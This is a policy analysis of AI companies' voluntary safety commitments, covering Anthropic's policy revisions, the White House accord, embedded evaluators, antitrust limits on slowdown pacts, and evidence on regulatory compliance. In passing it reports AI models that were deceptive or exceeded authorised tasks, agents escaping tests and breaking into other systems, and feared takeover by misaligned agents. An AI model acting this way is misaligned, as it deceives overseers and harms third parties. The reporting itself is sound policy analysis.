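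Anthropic did so again in 2025. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models that belonged to the level below. It withdrew this promise in March, as it approached the third level, arguing that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. On 14 May it narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Later that month it activated the third level for the first time.

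Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Anthropic may well be right, but it changed the standard shortly before it had to meet it. There is no mention of a rival in any of these revisions, so a company can weaken a voluntary promise simply because it finds the promise inconvenient or badly designed. A law that only removed competitive pressure would not address that.

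Anthropic kept its most expensive early promise. Its 2023 policy called for classifiers or similar technology on models at the third level, and Anthropic says the policy drove it to develop them. The company began using the classifiers in May 2025. By its own estimates, they needed far more computing then than its newest design does.

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test models before release and protect their weights. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a scoring scheme and applied it to the 16 companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

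These scores measure how much companies disclose, not how well they behave. A company benefits from protecting its weights, but revealing how it does so could make them less secure, so a zero may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. The study does show that outsiders could not confirm many of the promises two years after companies began making them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and others signed later. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with a framework in early 2026. If their count is complete, at least four signatories had not published one a year after the deadline. The signatories, including Anthropic, also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic's later decision to drop its own promise to pause is hard to reconcile with that agreement.

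### Whether the classifiers survived

A month after Amodei's warning about bioweapons classifiers, Anthropic revised its promises with competitors in mind. The revision is a useful test of the warning because the company could have made the classifiers conditional too, but it listed them among the safeguards it will keep whatever others do. Version 3.4 requires it to maintain "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" and a programme that rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks.

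This promise sets a minimum for how well the classifiers resist attack but lets Anthropic change how they work, so the company can replace an expensive design with a cheaper one. Anthropic says it could meet the third safety level on its own "at reasonable costs", but that this may not hold for higher levels. The promises it abandoned or made conditional were the expensive ones: long pauses, and security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its weights. A company that weighs the cost of a safeguard against the risk to its reputation would make the same choices.

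Anthropic has also kept working on the classifiers. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks in them at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, using an automated system that it compared with outsiders' findings from April to September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had published the goal and the deadline beforehand.

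Anthropic's promise now covers fewer types of weapons. The 2024 policy's threshold included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but version 3.0 kept only the first two. Anthropic gave no reason, though Williams and Freund suggest that it may no longer think the other two are likely to cause a catastrophe. The company may still screen for them, but the policy no longer requires it to.

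Other companies have strengthened their safety measures in some respects. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy within months of its release, and Anthropic reports that some companies have since added classifiers like its own. Anthropic attributes both changes to its example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, explains how such an influence could work. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so.

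This is plausible, but the person making the claim has the most reason to believe it. Rivals may have added classifiers because their own tests showed the same danger, or because they expected regulation. Not every company has been persuaded to add them, so an attacker can still choose a model from one that never did, even if no company ever removes a classifier to match a rival.

### Delays without a promise

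In the second half of 2026, both leading American developers held back models they could have sold or trained sooner. In the clearest case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

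OpenAI gave up weeks of sales of a finished flagship model while competing closely with other companies, which is not what we would expect if competition simply led companies to cut safety. But the faults also made the model a worse product, since a business that lets a model run its software will not want one that deceives it or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had its own reason for caution after the break-in at Hugging Face that July. The case therefore provides little evidence about how companies will handle bioweapons classifiers, which mostly protect people other than the customer.

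Anthropic's delays are closer to what its old policy had promised. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. The Straits Times reports that he attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, not to any incident, and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The extra time let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

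Anthropic will now voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends a rule requiring the industry to wait 60 to 90 days, about five times as long. That gap is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic were willing to slow down somewhat on its own but feared falling too far behind.

The newsletter Tech Trenches is unimpressed by the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The newsletter also notes that in October Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, listing it as a business risk, before Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure.

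The objection about timing is fair, but the delay is probably real. As the newsletter concedes, a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, which gives the October disclosure more weight than a blog post. Outside evaluators may also be able to check Anthropic's account, because the company has given them employee-like access since the autumn. The White House accord of September 2026 encouraged this step across the industry.

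## Agreements between rivals without a law

A company whose safeguards depend on what its rivals do has to guess what they are doing. Rivals could reduce this guesswork by making promises to one another. For such an agreement to hold without a law, its terms must be clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach, the companies must be able to check on one another, and a company must lose more than it gains by breaking the agreement. The agreement must also be legal, which is far from certain because deals between competitors are suspect under competition law.

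Clear terms, checks and penalties depend on each other. In the repeated game described earlier, a company keeps its safeguard only if it expects rivals to notice quickly and respond when it stops. If the terms are vague, rivals cannot be sure a breach has happened, and if they cannot see inside the company, they may learn of it too late.

AI companies have cooperated when they had little to lose. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, neither company gave up any sales or delayed a model, so neither had much to gain by backing out. Under an agreement to slow down, companies would have to delay models and could lose sales, so they would have much more to gain by backing out.

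### Proposals to slow down together

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". As Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. The companies therefore want a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules at the same time.

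Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The break-in at Hugging Face had also shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

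By pacing, Amodei means taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
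3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The third step has several levels. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as letting users produce biological weapons. The hardest would be a full slowdown. Amodei thus expects governments to agree most readily on preventing the kind of harm that a bioweapons classifier targets, which is also one of the cheapest to guard against.

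*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. They had not agreed on its terms. Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators, and said that AI progress should be slower than it could be. Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would do little about recursive self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

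Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development because, unlike a voluntary agreement, it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes this passage of his essay.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.

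The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any faults;
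- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of the above.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The text leaves open whether the four layers should become law. It sets no deadlines or penalties and names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

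These terms would make a breach hard to prove. The accord does not define "robust", and monitoring a model does not in itself block dangerous answers. A company could switch off its bioweapons classifier, keep measuring what its models can do and still argue that it was honouring the accord. Amodei's main request was a limit on how fast companies may improve their models, but none of the four layers includes one.

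### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of the accord defend it by comparing it with the alternatives. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, called it much better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Sanger (2026), who criticises the accord in other respects, agrees that the wait would be long. The Biden administration needed about 18 months to get China to accept a single sentence about keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. Domestic law can be slow too. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by the House's AI task force.

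The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, values the accord's flexibility. Companies can change their controls as the technology changes and choose a competent auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Auditors may find a weak process before it causes harm, and if something does go wrong, their reports could help a court decide whether a company was reckless or just unlucky. Cato adds that courts might in time treat the four layers as the industry's normal standard of care, which would pressure companies that never signed.

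In the second part of his essay, Amodei argues more generally that recruits' influence on rival companies is part of a "race to the top", in which companies sometimes also compete for customers and good press by being more responsible. He concedes that the leading company has the most influence, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Companies may treat a legal minimum as a target, but competing on safety gives them a reason to exceed it. Such competition works best for qualities that recruits and customers notice.

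The administration's other main argument, that regulation would help China overtake the United States, is less persuasive as a defence of this accord. If the companies carry out the four layers, they will spend as much money and time as they would under a law with the same content. The accord helps them against Chinese rivals more than a law would only if the law would require more or impose the same requirements clumsily, or if the companies do less than they promised. The fear of a clumsy law is reasonable, given Amodei's account of rules that seemed important beforehand and silly later.

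A company could also face a penalty for breaking a voluntary accord, even though the text sets none. Cato notes that the promises are public, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices, might punish a company that breaks them. It is uncertain, though, whether the FTC would act. Duball observes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

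Cato also objects that nobody knows whether a good audit would protect a company, whether the penalty would be a fine or something closer to a ban, or which agency would decide if controls are robust. This uncertainty gives the government wide discretion to punish companies it dislikes. It also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise one.

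### The case against the accord

Under the accord, each company monitors itself and picks its own auditor, and none has power over another, although Trump said they would be "policing each other". He also called the arrangement "morally binding". In the earlier two-company dilemma, a company gained 2 by secretly dropping its safeguard, so shame would have to outweigh that gain to deter it.

The accord also covers only those who signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. According to Cato, the accord has no provision for a new frontier developer that ignores it.

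Sanger's main objection is that the United States has tried this before. Joe Biden obtained similar promises from many of the same companies in July 2023, and outsiders could later confirm only about half of what they had promised. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden White House knew pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Since then, AI agents have escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems, and the developers have usually found out afterwards. Three of the signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) had disclosed such incidents before they signed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

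Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company, whose executives wanted faster testing, ignored them. The accord's second layer requires companies to "empower" an internal team, but that team may have little power in practice if it reports to executives who are under commercial pressure to move quickly.

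The accord goes beyond the 2023 pledge by asking for outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. This is weak evidence that the accord changed anything, because Altman had promised evaluators on the day Amodei's essay appeared.

Companies have continued to sign voluntary pacts. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes their theme as a "human-centred approach" to AI. An outsider would find it even harder to tell whether a company had followed this approach than whether its controls were robust.

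### Evaluators inside the companies

A slowdown is unusually hard to check from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts it with Cold War arms control. The superpowers could agree to cap their missiles because satellites could count them, but a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. This is why Amodei sees evaluators inside the companies as key to verifying any agreement.

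Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. On 16 November, OpenAI announced arrangements with four organisations, each with a narrower task. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

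The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The Anthropic column draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The OpenAI column draws on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

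| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| **Talking to staff** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Only staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| **What the company may withhold** | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material whose release is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property |
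| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance, but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Right of reply** | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

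These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

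Anthropic's terms are stronger, but only for METR. Its other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval before they publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic can therefore still block publication of the outside review that bears most directly on bioweapons safeguards, although it says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

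In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to take METR's word for much of the argument. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the company's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR still published its conclusion, which was awkward for Anthropic, two weeks before the company's shares began trading.

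That somewhat weakens the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic. Sacks made the charge in a September post quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), and The American Conservative gives details. METR takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But unlike banks, which do not choose their examiners, both AI companies chose their evaluators and can decline to renew them.

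### When cooperation is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as bare agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

A pact to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, because competitors would be deciding together how soon customers get better models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a safety motive would probably not save a pact that a court classified this way. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when an association of engineers claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Court said that the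 Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful.

An agreement to bear the same costs raises a similar problem. Suppose all frontier developers agree to run a classifier that adds 1% to their computing costs. None of them can then undercut the others by dropping it, which is the agreement's purpose but also makes it resemble collusion. A shared technical standard has a better chance in court than a joint pause, since companies would still compete on price and quality. Felstead counts standard-setting among the useful forms of cooperation but treats a coordinated pause as a hard case, even though it might be the most useful safety measure of all. The law is therefore strictest about pauses, which are among the expensive safeguards that companies are least likely to maintain alone.

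Each company is still free to slow down by itself or let evaluators in, because neither requires an agreement with a competitor, though it is hard to show where independent action ends. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed on something, and four executives praising an idea in different words is weak evidence of that. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise silence, which would make it harder for rivals to agree on terms.

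Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety and pacing. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for one. The positions are compatible if Altman meant testing and monitoring, which a company can do alone, and Amodei meant joint limits on speed.

The waiver found little support in Washington. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out small ones. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under the protection of a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's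 *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports Ferguson's and Kanter's remarks, and adds that the antitrust division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any AI company with a specific concern.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies have had little guidance since December 2024, when regulators withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Regulators asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A company can still ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

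Guidance would help most with sharing information about threats, as the agencies' reassuring 2014 statement on cybersecurity did. It would help less with a slowdown. The 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, and customers can still sue despite an agency's guidance. A president's approval does not prevent such suits either. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity because government officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. That ruling is relevant to the signatories of the White House accord, who meet regularly. Congress could pass an exemption that also protected companies from private suits, or it could require the slowdown itself, in which case the companies would be obeying a statute and not making an agreement with one another.

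## What makes companies obey a rule

A statute would settle the antitrust question, but companies can break statutes just as they can break voluntary commitments. The usual theory of when people break laws comes from Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar crime as well as robbery, so the theory extends easily to companies. There is little evidence yet on how AI developers respond to penalties, but researchers have measured how factories respond to inspectors, auditors and pressure from their peers.

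### The expected penalty

A company that cares only about its average profit complies when

p × f ≥ g

Here p is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes the company, f is the size of the punishment, and g is what the company gains by breaking the rule. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. In the two-company dilemma described earlier, a company that earned about 100 could gain 2 by dropping its safeguard. The fine has to be at least 10 if the regulator catches one violation in five, and at least 200, or about two periods' profit, if it catches one in a hundred.

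Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker therefore shows that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to check very rarely and impose enormous fines. Fines on companies soon reach a limit, because a regulator can't collect more than a company owns. In Becker's model, certain punishment deters better than severe punishment only when offenders like taking risks, though judges commonly believe it does so in general. A cautious offender fears a large, unlikely fine more than a small, likely one with the same average cost.

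Becker puts the other influences on an offender, including plain law-abidingness, into a single extra variable. For companies, it helps to separate them.

A company that gets caught can lose much more than the fine. Customers may leave, and a regulator that issues licences can withdraw them. If the regulator can stop the company in the example from selling for one period, the company loses about 99, and a chance of just over 2% of that loss is enough to outweigh its gain from breaking the rule. The threat works only if the company believes it, though, and a regulator may hesitate to switch off a product that hospitals and banks rely on.

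The person who decides may also have different interests from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch may accept the risk of a fine that shareholders would pay, but will be less willing to risk a personal fine or a prison sentence.

Employees who report violations raise the chance that a company is caught. For example, a company needs engineers to switch off a classifier, and any of them can tell the regulator if the law protects them from dismissal. Some managers also obey a law simply because it is the law, or because they want others to see them as law-abiding, even if nobody checks.

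The condition then becomes

p × (f + L) + m ≥ g

where L is what the company and its managers lose on discovery besides the fine, and m is how much they dislike breaking the law at all. The gain g already takes account of the lawsuits and lost reputation that a company would risk without the law, so L includes only what the law adds. Suppose that p is 10%, f is 5, L is 10 and m is 0.5. The left-hand side is then exactly 2, which is just enough, although the fine supplies only a quarter of it. A fine that looks too small on paper may therefore still work, but only if the other terms are real.

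### Protection from being undercut

A rule that binds every company also changes what each expects of the others. In the assurance game described earlier, a company wanted to keep its safeguard if its rival did too, but it had to be at least 75% confident that the rival would. An expected penalty of 1 for dropping the safeguard lowers that threshold to 25%. If the penalty is above 1.5, the company keeps its safeguard whatever it expects its rival to do.

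The same penalty also makes the rival more likely to comply, so the company has more confidence in its rival and needs less of it to comply itself. A modest penalty can therefore be enough for companies that want to keep a safeguard and fear only being undercut. Companies in a true dilemma still need the full penalty of 2. In both games, the penalty reassures a company only about rivals that the law covers and the regulator can check.

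### Inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace after a serious accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of inspections. California's workplace-safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection.

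Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not inspected. They counted injuries from insurance claims rather than companies' own injury logs, because inspectors often make a company keep fuller records, which makes its workplace look more dangerous.

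Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 9.4% estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be as small as 2%. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the improvement appeared to last at least five years. He estimated that one inspection prevents very roughly $230,000 in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings, about a tenth of an average company's yearly payroll.

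The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The evidence on sales is less reassuring, because the estimated 0.2% rise had a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points either way.

Levine called the design a randomised trial, the most convincing kind of evidence, but the Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they picked the comparison group themselves by matching industry, region and size. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error unlikely.

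The study measures how an inspection affects the company inspected. It cannot show how many other companies behave better because they might be next, so it is a weaker test of deterrence. Levine notes that inspectors may also have helped by giving managers information or making them more aware of hazards. These employers had a financial reason to listen, since he estimates that an inspection saved them and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. A bioweapons classifier would not save an AI developer comparable money, so an inspector would have to rely much more on penalties.

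Opponents of AI regulation also worry about delay. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports Sacks's warning that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules, and that China already regulates the labelling of AI-generated content more strictly than the United States does. His examples show that regulated industries can thrive, but they don't address the queues. Neither does the California study, because Cal/OSHA inspected workplaces that were already running. A rule that made developers wait for approval could cost them weeks of sales, while spot checks on models already in use would not.

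### Auditors in Gujarat

Governments often leave compliance checks to private auditors, whom the audited companies choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this arrangement on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator.

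The rules already included serious safeguards. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably did not take them.

The researchers sent independent teams to repeat the measurements without warning. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the independent teams found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

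For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed how the audits worked for two years:

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who pays** | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| **Repeat measurements** | None that the auditor expects | 20% of readings, without warning |
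| **Pay for accuracy** | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| **Readings that falsely show compliance** | 29% | About 5% |

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the reformed one. The dishonest reporting was therefore largely due to the incentives, and replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would not have been enough.

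Plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the sample. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

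The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even if some measurements were repeated.

Evaluators now working inside AI companies have a weaker form of the same conflict. Even METR, whose reputation depends on its independence, needs a company's goodwill to keep its access. No outside body does unannounced repeats of its work.

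### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The American chemical industry has tried self-regulation on a large scale. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. They promised to follow more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergencies.

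Responsible Care specified which activities companies should carry out, but not how much pollution they should cut. Members assessed themselves, and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors may punish one another.

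In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and type. Companies with worse records were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, and members improved no faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly in some of the analyses, but that difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies.

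Emissions across the whole chemical industry fell by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have contributed by drawing public attention to non-members. But the evidence does not show that joining made a company cleaner. Using data up to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimate in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

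The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. In the presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they attribute this to the money that accidents cost the company itself through liability and insurance. Cutting pollution often required expensive equipment and brought companies little in return, since the law did not regulate several of the pollutants.

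The accident result depends heavily on the statistical method. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 against 1.12. The 69% fall compares members with an estimate of how many accidents they would have had outside the programme. A second method, matching similar plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods show a reduction, and the contrast with pollution fits the theory. The theory implies that AI companies' self-regulation will do more for the monitoring of agents, which can damage their developer's own systems, than for bioweapons classifiers.

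Nuclear power is the best-known case in favour of self-regulation. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to examine every plant. In the early 2010s these visits took place every two years and lasted five to six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*.

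The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential but can put strong pressure on companies that perform poorly. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO can take a complaint to a company's board, and its pressure can lead the company to replace executives or shut down a plant. INPO's ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Some members resisted during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving INPO more authority.

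Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes the chair of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who says INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This counts in favour of self-regulation, because people who run reactors know where to look. But the NRC can close a plant, and King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time they wrote, INPO had twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

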